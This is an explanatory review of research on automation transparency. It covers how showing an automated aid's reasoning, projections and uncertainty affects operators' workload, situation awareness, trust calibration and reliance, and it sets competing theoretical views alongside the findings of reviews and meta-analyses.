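# How automation transparency affects workload, trust and reliance: what the evidence shows

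## What automation transparency is and how its effects are measured

Automation transparency is the display of an automated system's goals, reasoning, projected outcomes or limits, so that a person can understand the system and predict what it will do. That person may be a pilot, a ship's officer, a nuclear plant operator or someone choosing which drone to send on a mission. Because these systems are sometimes wrong, transparency is meant to help people follow good advice and reject bad advice by showing them how the system arrived at it.

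*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), for example, describes a laboratory task in which the participant must send one of two uninhabited vehicles to a search area. The vehicles are scored on how soon they arrive, how hard they are to spot and how little fuel they burn. The weights of these three qualities change from mission to mission (for example, 80%, 10% and 10%), and conditions along the route, such as rain, raise or lower the scores. A decision aid called the Recommender calculates the scores and recommends one vehicle as Plan A. The participant has 25 seconds to accept Plan A or choose Plan B, the other vehicle.

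The plain display shows the participant which vehicle the Recommender advises, but the only part of the calculation it shows is how much weight each quality had. The fuller display has a table marking which vehicle came out better on each quality, and three bar graphs showing the conditions included in the calculation, the amount added or subtracted for each, and the final score. If the Recommender leaves rain out of the calculation, a participant using the fuller display can catch the mistake by noticing that there is a rain symbol on the map but none above the bar. The plain display gives no sign of the omission.

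### What counts as transparency

The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines transparency as "the understandability and predictability of the system". The definition comes from a 2003 book by Mica Endsley, a researcher in human factors (the study of how people work with equipment), and two co-authors. The report divides transparency into display transparency, which gives a person a real-time understanding of what the system is doing, and explainability, which gives a backward-looking account of the logic or factors behind an action or recommendation.

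Later authors often keep only half of this distinction. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) quotes the phrase about real-time understanding as the Academies' definition of transparency in general, but the committee wrote it only for display transparency. The error matters a little because the committee expected that, when time is short, people would decide from the live display, and explanations would mainly improve their mental model (their working idea of how the system behaves) for the next occasion. The Recommender's bar graphs have features of both, because they explain its reasoning but the participant sees them live, before deciding.

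In computer networking and the remote operation of machines, "transparent" means nearly the opposite. It describes a technology so well designed that its users do not notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this "seeing-through" transparency and contrast it with the "seeing-into" kind that human-factors researchers mean. Their example of a see-through system is MCAS, the automatic flight-control function at the centre of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, which its developers designed to run out of the pilots' sight. The rest of this report is about seeing-into transparency, which older papers sometimes call visibility or observability.

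Transparency is separate from reliability, which is the share of cases in which a system is right. The Recommender is right on 75% of missions whichever display the participant has, so the fuller display can only change how the participant judges its advice. A display may include facts about reliability, such as a record of past performance, or confidence information, which is the system's estimate of how likely a particular piece of advice is to be right. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats confidence information as a separate design choice, since a user can learn the system's estimate without knowing how the system works.

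Adding data to a screen does not by itself make automation transparent. In the vehicle task, both displays show the map, the weights and the route conditions, and the fuller display adds only information about how the Recommender used them. *A pilot-wellness-informed ecological framework for human-autonomy teaming in future fighter aviation* makes a similar distinction between displays that help and displays that show everything indiscriminately, which can add work. A helpful display lets a pilot learn what information the system has, the reasons for its advice, its next action and its uncertainty.

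Experiments follow this distinction less closely than definitions do. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five early studies for Australia's defence science agency, and in all five the "more transparent" condition was the one with more information. If such an experiment finds no benefit, it may have tested a poor addition to the screen, and the result would then be weak evidence about transparency as defined.

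Researchers also disagree about whether transparency belongs to the operator or the interface. Bhaskara describes it as the operator's awareness of what an autonomous system is doing and intends to do. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014) describes it as an interface's capacity to help an operator comprehend a system's intent, performance, plans and reasoning. The second definition is better for experiments, because if transparency is awareness, the claim that transparency improves awareness is true by definition and can't be tested.

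### Situation awareness and the SAT model

Situation awareness is knowing what is going on around you well enough to act. Endsley's 1988 definition, which the National Academies still use, has three levels, each building on the one below it: perceiving the elements of a situation, comprehending what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. Bhaskara gives the example of a fighter pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together in a certain place (Level 1), understands what their grouping and position indicate about their objectives (Level 2), and judges how likely they are to attack (Level 3).

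Automation tends to reduce this awareness. Drivers, pilots and plant operators pay less attention to systems that nearly always work. People who monitor a system for long stretches become slower to notice that something has gone wrong and slower to understand it, a condition researchers call being out of the loop. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) describes an "automation conundrum": the more automation designers add, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when they have to.

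Endsley proposes the design principle that automation must be transparent to the people who use it. Under this principle, users should be able to see the information a system takes in, how it interprets that information and what future events it projects. They should know its current mode, its goals, the functions assigned to it, how well it is performing, whether it can handle the present situation and the next one, and what it is about to do. They should also know where its information comes from, how reliable that information is and how confident the system's assessments are. Endsley accepts that long explanations can overload people who must decide quickly, and for fast-moving work she prefers transparency that users can take in from the interface as events unfold.

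Chen and colleagues, at the US Army Research Laboratory, turned the three levels of awareness into three kinds of display content in their Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which has guided much of the later experimental work. ("Agent" here means a system with some independence of action.) Level 1 shows the operator the agent's current state, goals, intentions and proposed actions. Level 2 adds its reasoning, including the constraints it considered. Level 3 adds its projections of the likely consequences and the chance of success or failure, along with the uncertainty in both. In one of the convoy experiments that Bhaskara reviewed, the low-transparency message contained only a recommendation to change the convoy's path, and the more transparent message added the reason, which was dense fog in the area. In the vehicle task, the plain display corresponds roughly to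 Level 1 and the fuller display to all three levels together.

Endsley's levels describe what a person knows, whereas the SAT levels describe what a display contains. Endsley's levels also build on one another, since a pilot cannot understand what other aircraft are doing without first perceiving them. Chen and colleagues did not think an operator always needs every SAT level. Someone in a hurry might do well enough with the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning. Most experimenters still add the levels cumulatively, comparing Level 1 with Levels 1 and 2 and then with all three, so their results rarely show what effect projections would have without reasoning.

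Studies define the levels of transparency differently. Among those that Bhaskara reviewed, one team added uncertainty at the third step, while two others added projected outcomes at the third and uncertainty at a fourth. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (2025) also has three levels modelled on Endsley's, but it places the agent's goals at Level 2 and its planned actions at Level 3, whereas Chen and colleagues place both at Level 1. Skraaning and colleagues found inconsistencies even between interfaces from the laboratory that created the SAT model, and concluded that it was too early to call the model verified or validated as a framework for design. Because "Level 3 transparency" can refer to different information in different studies, it helps to check what each interface displayed.

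### Trust, reliance and the ways they go wrong

Trust is an attitude: the belief that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose something. This is the definition that John Lee and Katrina See gave in 2004 and that the National Academies adopted. Reliance is behaviour, what the person actually does with the system, such as accepting its advice or leaving it unchecked. The two usually move together, but they can part company. An operator who doubts an aid may follow it anyway for lack of the skill to do the job by hand, and one who thinks well of it may double-check when a mistake would be costly. (Some authors reserve "reliance" for taking no action while an alarm is silent, and use "compliance" for acting when it sounds. Here reliance covers both.)

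Trust and reliance are both distinct from trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the case at hand, and overtrust is trust that exceeds that reliability. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) recounts Lee and See's argument that calibration depends on accurate information about a system's purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues give the example of an uninhabited vehicle whose purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Information about its process would cover whether its algorithm merely watches an area or identifies threats within a certain distance. Information about its performance would include the fact that it does badly on some kinds of terrain.

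Calibrating trust can mean lowering it. Chen and colleagues did not expect trust to rise with transparency, since people who learn that a system is unreliable should trust it less. A higher trust score after a transparent display is therefore not in itself a success. The Recommender gives bad advice on one mission in four, so a display that persuaded participants to trust its advice completely would have harmed them.

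When a person accepts or rejects an aid's advice, there are four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues name them using terms from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to measure how well people tell a signal from noise.

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Hit (proper use) | Miss (disuse) |
| Advice is wrong | False alarm (misuse) | Correct rejection (proper disuse) |

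A "false alarm" here is a mistake by the person, whether or not an alarm sounded. Misuse is accepting wrong advice, and disuse is rejecting right advice. Outside the laboratory, an operator can also rightly overrule the system but then choose something equally wrong. Chen and colleagues list this simply as an error. It cannot happen when there are only two vehicles to choose from.

Chen and colleagues also match each outcome to a state of trust, pairing misuse with overtrust and disuse with distrust. This matching works as a rule of thumb over many decisions but poorly for any single one. Someone whose trust in a 75% reliable aid is perfectly calibrated will still accept some wrong advice, because they can't always tell it from right advice.

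Automation bias is one cause of misuse. It means using the automation's output instead of checking for oneself or, in the wording that Tatasciore and colleagues quote, as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". Misuse can also occur without automation bias, as when a participant studies the bar graphs, misreads one and accepts a bad plan. A participant who accepts every plan unread shows automation bias even when the plan is right.

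### Measuring workload, awareness, trust and time

Workload is the mental demand that a task places on a person. Researchers usually measure it with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task or a block of tasks. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and their own performance, and researchers combine the ratings into one score or report them separately. Ratings for a whole block don't distinguish its easy moments from its hard ones. In the vehicle task, participants instead rate their workload from 1 to 10 after every mission, within five seconds, on a scale that comes from air traffic control research. Repeated ratings show how workload changes, but each one briefly interrupts the participant. Other researchers infer workload from physiological signals, or from how well people manage a second task at the same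 time.

The best-known test of situation awareness is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Experimenters freeze the simulation without warning, blank the displays and ask questions that match the three levels: where the vehicle is, what it is doing and why, and what it will do next. They then check the answers against the actual state of the simulation. In one of the studies that Bhaskara reviewed, participants watched a simulated robot squad member deal with obstacles on its route and answered SAGAT questions about it. Asking people to rate their own awareness is much easier, but it is not a good substitute because people often do not know what they have missed. A meta-analysis of 37 studies, which Endsley cites, found that these ratings correlated very poorly with objective measures of awareness.

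Researchers measure trust with questionnaires. In the vehicle task, participants rate their agreement with six statements on a five-point scale after each block of 100 missions. Researchers can use a single score of this kind to tell whether trust rose on average, but not whether it rose on missions where the Recommender was right and fell on those where it was wrong, as calibration would require. Bhaskara therefore treats correct acceptance and correct rejection of advice as the evidence of calibration, and considers subjective trust separately.

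Decision time is hard to interpret without accuracy figures. Quicker decisions under a transparent display may mean that the display makes checking easier, or that people have stopped checking. Experimenters using the vehicle task count only the time for correct decisions, but this does not rule out the second explanation, because people who accept a mostly reliable aid's advice without checking it are usually correct.

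### Hit rates, correct rejections, d′ and c

The hit rate is the share of right advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the person rejects. Either rate alone can mislead, because a person can get a perfect hit rate by accepting all advice or a perfect correct rejection rate by rejecting all of it. To account for this, signal detection theory separates sensitivity, which is how well the person tells right advice from wrong, from response bias, which is the person's general tendency to agree or disagree.

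The theory supposes that each piece of advice leaves the person with some impression of how sound it is. Right advice makes a better impression on average, but impressions vary, and the two bell curves of impressions overlap. The person accepts whenever the impression passes a certain cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations. Response bias is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them. If H is the hit rate and F is the share of wrong advice that the person accepts (one minus the correct rejection rate), then, for two curves of equal spread:

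d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A proportion of .50 becomes 0, .85 becomes about 1.04 and .30 becomes about −0.52. A d′ of zero means the person cannot tell right advice from wrong. A c of zero means the person has no bias towards agreeing or disagreeing, and the more negative c is, the more readily the person agrees. The formulas don't work for proportions of exactly 0 or 1, where z is infinite, so researchers move such values slightly inwards. For example, a participant who rejects all 20 wrong recommendations is given an F of 0.5/20, or .025, instead of 0.

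An invented example shows how the measures work. An aid gives advice 100 times and is right 80 times. With a plain display, people accept 85% of the right advice and reject 70% of the wrong advice. That makes 68 hits and 14 correct rejections, or 82 good decisions in 100. Since H is .85 and F is .30, d′ is 1.04 + 0.52, or about 1.56, and c is about −0.26. When the designers add the system's reasoning to the display, the hit rate rises to .92 and the correct rejection rate stays at .70. The table compares this result (display A) with a second invented one (display B), in which the hit rate stays at .85 and the correct rejection rate rises to .81.

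| | Plain display | Display A | Display B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | .85 | .92 | .85 |
| Correct rejection rate | .70 | .70 | .81 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 1.56 | 1.93 | 1.91 |
| Response bias, c | −0.26 | −0.44 | −0.08 |
| Good decisions in 100 | 82 | about 88 | about 84 |
| Wrong advice accepted, out of 20 | 6 | 6 | about 4 |

Display A raises sensitivity (d′) and increases overall accuracy from 82% to about 88%, but people still accept the same six pieces of bad advice. The whole gain comes from accepting more good advice, and the fall in c from −0.26 to −0.44 reflects this shift towards agreement. Display B produces nearly the same rise in d′ by helping people reject more bad advice. Its overall accuracy is lower than Display A's only because wrong advice is rare. With an aid that is right 80 times in 100, a person who accepted everything without reading it would already score 80%.

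Which display is better depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. In the vehicle task, accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice both result in sending the worse vehicle, so display A is better. When the person's job is to stop the system's occasional errors, the relevant comparison is six against four.

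## Three views of what transparency does to the operator

Researchers mostly agree on what transparent displays are for, but disagree about how they affect operators. Some expect better awareness and judgement for little extra effort (the awareness view). Others expect operators either to spend attention they need elsewhere or to skip the new information and agree with the system more readily (the attention view). A third group doubts that there is a general answer, because the displays and the systems behind them differ so much (the design view). Few researchers hold only one of these views. For example, Chen and colleagues, who built the SAT model, expected added information to require some effort, and Tatasciore and colleagues, who test transparent displays, worry that people will agree with the system too much.

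### The awareness view

People who supervise automation need to know what it is doing, and if the display doesn't show them, they have to work it out. In the version of the vehicle task that Tatasciore and colleagues used, a participant who wants to check Plan A on the plain display must read six scores off the map, three for each vehicle, decide which of four environmental factors lie on a vehicle's path, add or subtract their effects, and apply the weights. With the fuller display, the participant can compare the Recommender's workings with the map and look for a discrepancy, which is usually easier than doing the whole calculation.

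On the awareness view, a transparent display gives people more to read but saves them the larger task of working out what the system is doing. Endsley proposes such displays as an answer to the automation conundrum, in which people lose awareness as automation becomes more reliable. Handing some of the work back to people might restore their awareness, but it would also lose some of the benefit of automation. If people can see what the system is doing and what it will do next, they can stay aware without doing the work themselves.

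Training alone can't keep an operator's mental model of a machine-learning system up to date. The National Academies committee points out that such a system can change its behaviour after people have trained with it, and that people may use it in situations it wasn't trained for. Some researchers therefore conclude that a live display matters more for these systems than it did for older automation.

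Chen and colleagues argue that transparency improves performance by helping operators calibrate their trust. The right information helps the operator understand how reliable the system is and where it fails. The operator can then trust the system as much as its reliability warrants, accepting good advice and overriding bad advice. They also distinguish two errors that come from overtrust. In an error of omission, the operator misses a problem because the automation raised no alarm. In an error of commission, the operator follows the automation despite signs that it is wrong. A live display of the system's state should help prevent errors of omission, and a display of its reasoning should help prevent errors of commission.

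Chen's group developed the case in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018). For example, an agent might plan around three constraints and show all three to the operator. The operator may know, from an intelligence report that the agent never received, that one of them no longer matters, and can tell the agent to ignore it. Without the display, the operator might never realise that the plan could be improved. Transparency therefore lets the operator and the agent improve a plan together, as well as helping the operator decide whether to accept it. Chen's group also argues that operators can trust a system more when it shows its uncertainty, even if it is less reliable, because they learn that it will flag the cases in which it may fail. Such trust can be well calibrated as long as the flags are accurate.

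Chen and colleagues expected workload to rise with the amount of information on the screen, because the operator has to read and process it. They thought that designers could offset some of this increase by having the system do difficult calculations, such as the chance that a plan will succeed, and by combining information in a single graphic. One approach, ecological interface design, shows abstract quantities as visual features that people take in at a glance, such as the thickness or angle of a line. The claim that transparency adds little workload is therefore about well-designed displays. A page of text containing the same facts might add a good deal.

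### The attention view

A display helps only the people who read it, and reading it takes time away from other tasks. The attention view relies on a theory of who reads what, which grew out of research on instrument panels. In the 1950s and 1960s, the psychologist John Senders studied how people watch a bank of dials. After glancing at a pointer, an observer becomes unsure of its position sooner if it moves quickly, so people must check fast pointers more often than slow ones. Senders used a theorem from communications engineering to calculate that a person should look at least twice per cycle of the pointer's fastest movement. That means looking at least every second if the fastest cycle takes two seconds, but only every ten seconds if it takes 20.

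Later models added the effort of looking and the value of the information. In the model developed by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, four things determine where people look: how much a place stands out, how much effort it takes to look there, how likely it is to show something new, and how much the new information would matter. Tatasciore and colleagues describe the general idea in terms of perceived expected value, meaning that people are more likely to attend to information, and to think hard about it, when they expect it to help them with the task.

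Checking a reliable aid is like checking a slow dial, since most checks turn up nothing. The value of checking therefore falls quickly as reliability rises. In an invented example, suppose that a participant loses 100 points for sending the wrong vehicle and that a careful check exposes 80% of the Recommender's errors. If the Recommender is right on 75% of missions, a check saves 0.25 × 0.80 × 100 = 20 points on average. At 95% reliability the same check saves 4 points, and at 99% it saves less than one. If the participant considers the effort of a check as bad as losing 5 points, and every mission looks alike, it makes sense to check the 75% aid every time and the 95% aid never.

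The same arithmetic can support the awareness view. If a fuller display cuts the effort of a check from 5 points to 3, checking the 95% aid becomes worthwhile. But people act on the error rate they expect, which may be wrong. If the fuller display also convinces the participant that the aid is right 98% of the time, a check seems to save only 1.6 points, and the participant stops checking. The theory doesn't establish which effect is larger, so it can't by itself show that transparency reduces checking.

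Infrequent checking is not always a fault. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that an operator who misses a failure is complacent only if they looked less often than an ideal monitor would have. Even an ideal monitor will miss some failures, because it can look at only one thing at a time. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes one standard for ideal monitoring, a model that assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation with one automated task. In that model, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation was. So people who look less at reliable automation may be sensibly saving effort in one setting and making a mistake in another.

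The problem is worse when operators have other work to do. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) links complacency to situations in which manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention, as they often do in a cockpit or control room. A new panel gives operators one more place to look and may clutter the screen. Some researchers cited by the National Academies committee think operators in demanding military settings will be too busy to evaluate an AI system as it works. They would put the explanations into training and briefings beforehand, or into reviews afterwards.

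People may also check less than they would if they followed the arithmetic. Tatasciore and colleagues cite the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people prefer to decide with as little mental effort as they can. Letting people ask for the fuller display might help, because someone who chooses to see the information presumably expects to gain from it and may read it more carefully.

The attention view explains why people might ignore a transparent display, but it also suggests why the display might make them agree with the system more. The National Academies committee draws on Lee and See's account of trust, in which people may trust a system because it makes them feel safe, because it resembles something they already trust, or because they have followed its reasoning and found it sound. For example, people may trust an explanation in a pilot's vocabulary partly because they trust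 pilots, regardless of its content. Only following the reasoning tests whether it is correct, and this takes the most time. A busy operator may instead take the presence of a neat set of bar graphs as a sign that the system has worked properly.

A recommended answer may discourage people from reading the information that comes with it. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, point out that nearly all transparency experiments present the information alongside a recommendation. Participants who already have an answer gain less from reading the information than those who must use it to decide. Gegoff and colleagues also cite a computational model of automation use in which people suppress decisions that go against the recommendation. If these arguments are right, designers could get people to read more carefully by removing the recommendation, though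 people would then have to do more of the work.

### Miller's case against explained recommendations

Researchers in explainable AI try to make the outputs of AI models understandable to people, usually by giving decision-makers a recommendation with reasons attached. The computer scientist Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, argues that this approach takes control away from decision-makers and interferes with how people reason. Miller asks readers to imagine two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always gives you an answer, confident or not, and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, gives you the evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, and leaves the decision to you. Miller thinks most decision aids behave like Bluster.

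The argument assumes that people make sense of something puzzling by thinking of possible explanations, looking for evidence for and against each one, and settling on whichever fits best. Philosophers call this abductive reasoning. A doctor looking at a skin lesion, for example, would consider the diseases that might have caused it. If an aid displays "melanoma" with an explanation, the doctor also has to work out why the aid reached that conclusion and whether the reasoning is sound. That extra work may keep the doctor from properly considering the other diseases.

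Miller calls this fixation and thinks it can lead to misuse or disuse, since the doctor may fixate on the machine's answer or on a different one. The usual explanations do little to reduce it because they are one-sided. An account of why the aid chose A over B contains the evidence for A and against B, so a doctor who suspects B gets no help in making the case for it. Miller describes this as persuasion. Making people give their own answer before they see the machine's, a form of cognitive forcing, is an improvement, but Miller still considers it Bluster with the machine's answer delayed.

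Miller proposes evaluative AI, in which the aid supplies evidence and the person chooses which possibilities to examine. In Miller's sketch of a tool for skin lesions, the system narrows seven diseases to three likely ones without choosing among them. A doctor who selects basal cell carcinoma sees that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it.

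Miller states several of the proposal's limits. It suits medium- or high-stakes decisions when there is enough time to explore the options, while recommendations may work better for decisions made in large numbers. People who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and weighing evidence on both sides is unlikely to reduce mental effort. Later tests have had mixed results. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found in *Towards the New XAI* that the approach improved decisions, but *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports no improvement and only superficial use of the evidence.

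Miller's criticism also fits some transparent displays better than others. The Recommender names a Plan A, as Bluster would, but its fuller display also marks the qualities on which Plan B is better, which gives participants some of the evidence against its advice. Participants have only 25 seconds, however, which leaves them little time to explore.

### The design view

Holders of the design view think both arguments may be right, for different displays and machines. Skraaning and colleagues compare two systems that are hidden from the operator. One is MCAS, on the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing gave this aircraft larger engines, placed further forward and higher on the wing, which made it easier for pilots to raise the nose too steeply. MCAS pushed the nose down automatically so that the aircraft would handle like earlier 737s. In both 737 MAX accidents, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS wrongly.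 The pilots had to correct the fault by hand, but the flight manual did not mention the system, and nothing in the cockpit showed them what it was doing.

Electronic stability control in cars works as silently as MCAS did. It compensates for lost grip during braking and steering, and Skraaning and colleagues see little reason to show drivers how. A driver in a skid has no time to review what the system is doing and no decision to make about it. On this reading, the two cases differ in whether a person may have to step in. Pilots needed to see what MCAS was doing because it could fail in a way that only they could correct.

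Skraaning and colleagues expect that showing operators everything about advanced automation would overload them. They suggest a "translucent" middle course, in which operators get a simplified rationale for what the system does, enough to justify relying on it but not to fully understand how it works. They leave open whether designers could use any general features of a task to choose between showing, hiding and partly showing this information.

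The type of automation may matter as well as its reliability. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) distinguishes automation that runs a single component of a nuclear plant, such as a controller or an interlock, from an agent that takes over whole procedures. A plant display can show a component's state and effect in one place, but it has to show far more to let an operator follow an agent's work across many components and steps.

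Designers also differ in what they show. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson (2020), in *A Review of Transparency (seeing-into) Models*, reviewed the models meant to guide these choices, of which SAT is only one. Rajabiyazdi (2023), in *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making*, asks whether comparing transparency studies means comparing "apples to bananas". The studies differ in whether the interface adds one type of information about the automation or several at once. They also differ in how many tasks participants have, and some tasks need far more skill than others.

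Even the same kind of information can take different forms. In an experiment that Rajabiyazdi describes, a machine-learning aid estimated whether parts of a hydraulic system, such as a pump or a valve, needed replacing. One display explained the estimate with a graph of how much weight each feature carried, another with decision rules, and another with both. All three disclose the system's reasoning, which is Level 2 in the SAT model. But a person can follow rules step by step to a conclusion, whereas weights show which features mattered most but not necessarily how the system combined them. If the forms have different effects, a designer can't choose between them using an average effect of "transparency".

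The design view's weakness is that almost any mixed results will seem to support it. To test it, its proponents have to say in advance which feature matters, such as whether the display would reveal the particular error or whether the operator can intervene. Similar effects across very different displays, tasks and users would count against it.

### What each view predicts

Stated as predictions about what happens when designers make a display more transparent, the views look like this:

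| | Awareness view | Attention view | Design view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Little change if the design is good | Higher for people who read the additions; no higher for people who skip them | Lower where the display saves searching; higher where it adds details that nobody needs |
| Hit rate | Higher | Higher, because people agree more | Higher where the information bears on the decision |
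| Correct rejection rate | Higher | Unchanged or lower | Higher where the display exposes the error |
| Trust | Closer to actual reliability | Higher, deserved or not | Depends on what the display reveals |

The awareness view and the attention view both imply a higher hit rate, so the correct rejection rate is much more useful for telling them apart. In signal detection terms, the awareness view implies a rise in sensitivity (d′) with no particular change in response bias (c). The attention view, in its strongest form, implies a more negative c and little change in d′. Real results may fall in between. In the earlier invented example, d′ rose and c became more negative with Display A, which could be taken as support for either view.

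Workload ratings are ambiguous in a similar way. Participants may report less effort because the display made checking easier or because they didn't check. Higher trust fits the awareness view if the trust is warranted and the attention view if it isn't.

The three views differ on five questions. The first is whether people with a transparent display reject more bad advice or just accept more advice of every kind. The second is whether the display saves more work than it adds, even for someone with other tasks. The third is whether trust falls when the display reveals a poor system. The fourth is whether the same information would help more without a recommendation beside it. The fifth is whether an answer for one display and one kind of automation applies to others.

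## Whether reviews and meta-analyses find an average benefit

Researchers have synthesized the experiments on transparency at least six times. Four of the six syntheses lean towards a benefit for performance. The other two, both written or co-written by Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, found the evidence inconclusive. The syntheses disagree partly because they used different methods and partly because they included different experiments.

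### Reviews that compare results study by study

The earliest synthesis is Bhaskara's 2017 report. In its five studies, participants supervised vehicles, a robot or a team of soldiers. Each study added information to the display in three or four steps. The clearest benefit came from an experiment by Mercado and colleagues, whose participants chose between two plans for a group of uninhabited vehicles:

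| What the display showed | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Basic plan | 76% | 55% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% |
| Plan, reasoning and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

Other experiments were less encouraging. People guiding a convoy accepted wrong advice less often when an agent explained why it recommended a new route, but more often again when it also showed how old its information was. In a route-planning task, participants who saw the projected use of resources burned more fuel than those who saw only the reasoning. Bhaskara concluded that showing the reasoning usually helps, but that adding more information does not reliably help and may overwhelm people.

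Some of the evidence for overload is weaker than it looks. Only one of the five studies measured situation awareness, and its participants scored best when the display included projected outcomes. When the display also showed uncertainty, scores no longer differed significantly from those with plainer displays, and Bhaskara took this as a sign of too much information. But these scores weren't significantly lower than the best ones either, so the added information may have done no harm.

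*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) describes two later reviews, both from 2020. Each covered five experiments, two of which appeared in both. Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft found emerging evidence that transparency helps people use automation accurately. They also thought it might improve awareness and increase workload, though the workload finding was based on pupil size in one experiment. Rajabiyazdi and Jamieson judged that efforts to validate the models of transparency were largely incomplete or inconclusive.

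Van de Merwe and colleagues searched more widely. They followed PRISMA, a standard procedure in which reviewers set their search terms and inclusion rules in advance. They found 1,714 articles in three databases and kept 17 after removing duplicates and screening the rest. All were peer-reviewed experiments that compared degrees of transparency in safety-critical fields and measured awareness, workload or performance. About half were military.

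Nine of the 17 studies measured situation awareness. Some found an improvement and others no effect, but none found a decline. Only two found higher workload, and one of these inferred it from how long people's eyes rested on the display, which may only mean they were reading the new symbols. No study found that transparency made decisions about the automation's proposals less accurate, though one found slower responses. The worst result came from an experiment by Skraaning and Jamieson, in which nuclear operators noticed fewer problems when they had separate displays of what a plant-wide agent was doing.

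Van de Merwe and colleagues concluded that transparency shows promise for awareness and performance, without added workload, when people respond to a system's proposals or supervise it. The evidence was less clear for people who only monitor. For those who respond to proposals, however, the conclusion about awareness is based on a single experiment, in which awareness improved on SAGAT but not on a self-rating scale. Only five of the 17 studies measured awareness, workload and performance together, and 12 used participants who were not experts in the task.

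### Meta-analyses that average the size of the effect

A meta-analysis converts the results of different studies to a common scale and averages them. The scale is often Cohen's d, the difference between two conditions' average scores divided by the standard deviation. Cohen's d is different from the d′ of signal detection theory. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

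The largest synthesis, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), covers 81 studies. *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use and Corresponding Attitudes* (Short, 2026) reports the average effects that synthesis found for adding or increasing transparency, overall and separately for routine work and for recovery after the automation fails. "Dependence" here means how often people use the automation when it is available, which is a form of reliance.

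| Outcome | Overall | Routine tasks | Failure recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1.12 |
| Dependence | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Error rate | −0.99 | −1.02 | −0.44 |

The overall effects on trust and errors are large on Cohen's scale. The fall in errors is welcome, but it could come from people agreeing more often with aids that are usually right. There is some reason to worry about this, because dependence rose most and errors fell least in failure recovery, when the automation had failed, although errors did still fall. The averages for dependence and errors may also come from different sets of experiments, in which case they do not describe the same people.

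In a doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto, *The Effects of Automation Transparency on Human Performance*, Rajabiyazdi (2023) reached a more sceptical conclusion. Rajabiyazdi screened 660 articles from a search and 629 from reference lists, and found 46 eligible experiments. Each had to assign conditions at random, put participants in a situation with uncertainty and something at stake, and disclose information about the automation. Each also had to make one of three predefined comparisons: adding one type of information, two types, or more than two.

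Thirty of the experiments measured task performance, but not all of them could be averaged together. In *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in one analysis and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average in studies like these. In an October 2023 presentation of the thesis, Rajabiyazdi went further, reporting "little evidence that automation transparency is a generalizable principle".

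Ten studies may be too few to detect a real average benefit, so failing to find one does not mean the benefit is zero. Whether transparency is a general principle depends more on how much its effects vary between systems. A principle that helps with most systems but does serious harm with a few would be a poor guide, even if its average effect were positive.

### Why counting and averaging can disagree

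Van de Merwe and colleagues recorded whether each outcome improved, worsened or showed no effect, because the studies reported their statistics too inconsistently to average. Counting this way can hide a real benefit when experiments are small. Suppose a display improves performance by 0.4 standard deviations, and ten teams each test it on two groups of 20 people. Each team has about a one-in-four chance of a statistically significant result. A reviewer would typically count two or three improvements and seven or eight results of "no effect", and might call the evidence mixed. Averaging the ten results would usually show the benefit clearly.

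Counting can also make the evidence look better than it is. Imagine ten experiments, each with two groups of 50 people, that find these effects on performance:

0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, −0.6, −0.9

Eight of the ten results favour transparency. Five of those are significant, and the other three are too small to be significant. The remaining two results show harm, and both are significant. A reviewer who counted the results would probably report a trend towards a benefit.

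The average effect across the ten results is 0.23, but how sure we can be of it depends on whether we assume that transparency has the same true effect everywhere. If it does, the results differ only because each team happened to test different people, which with groups of 50 gives each result a variance of about 0.04. The actual variance among the results is 0.33, so about 0.29 must come from real differences between the displays, tasks or participants.

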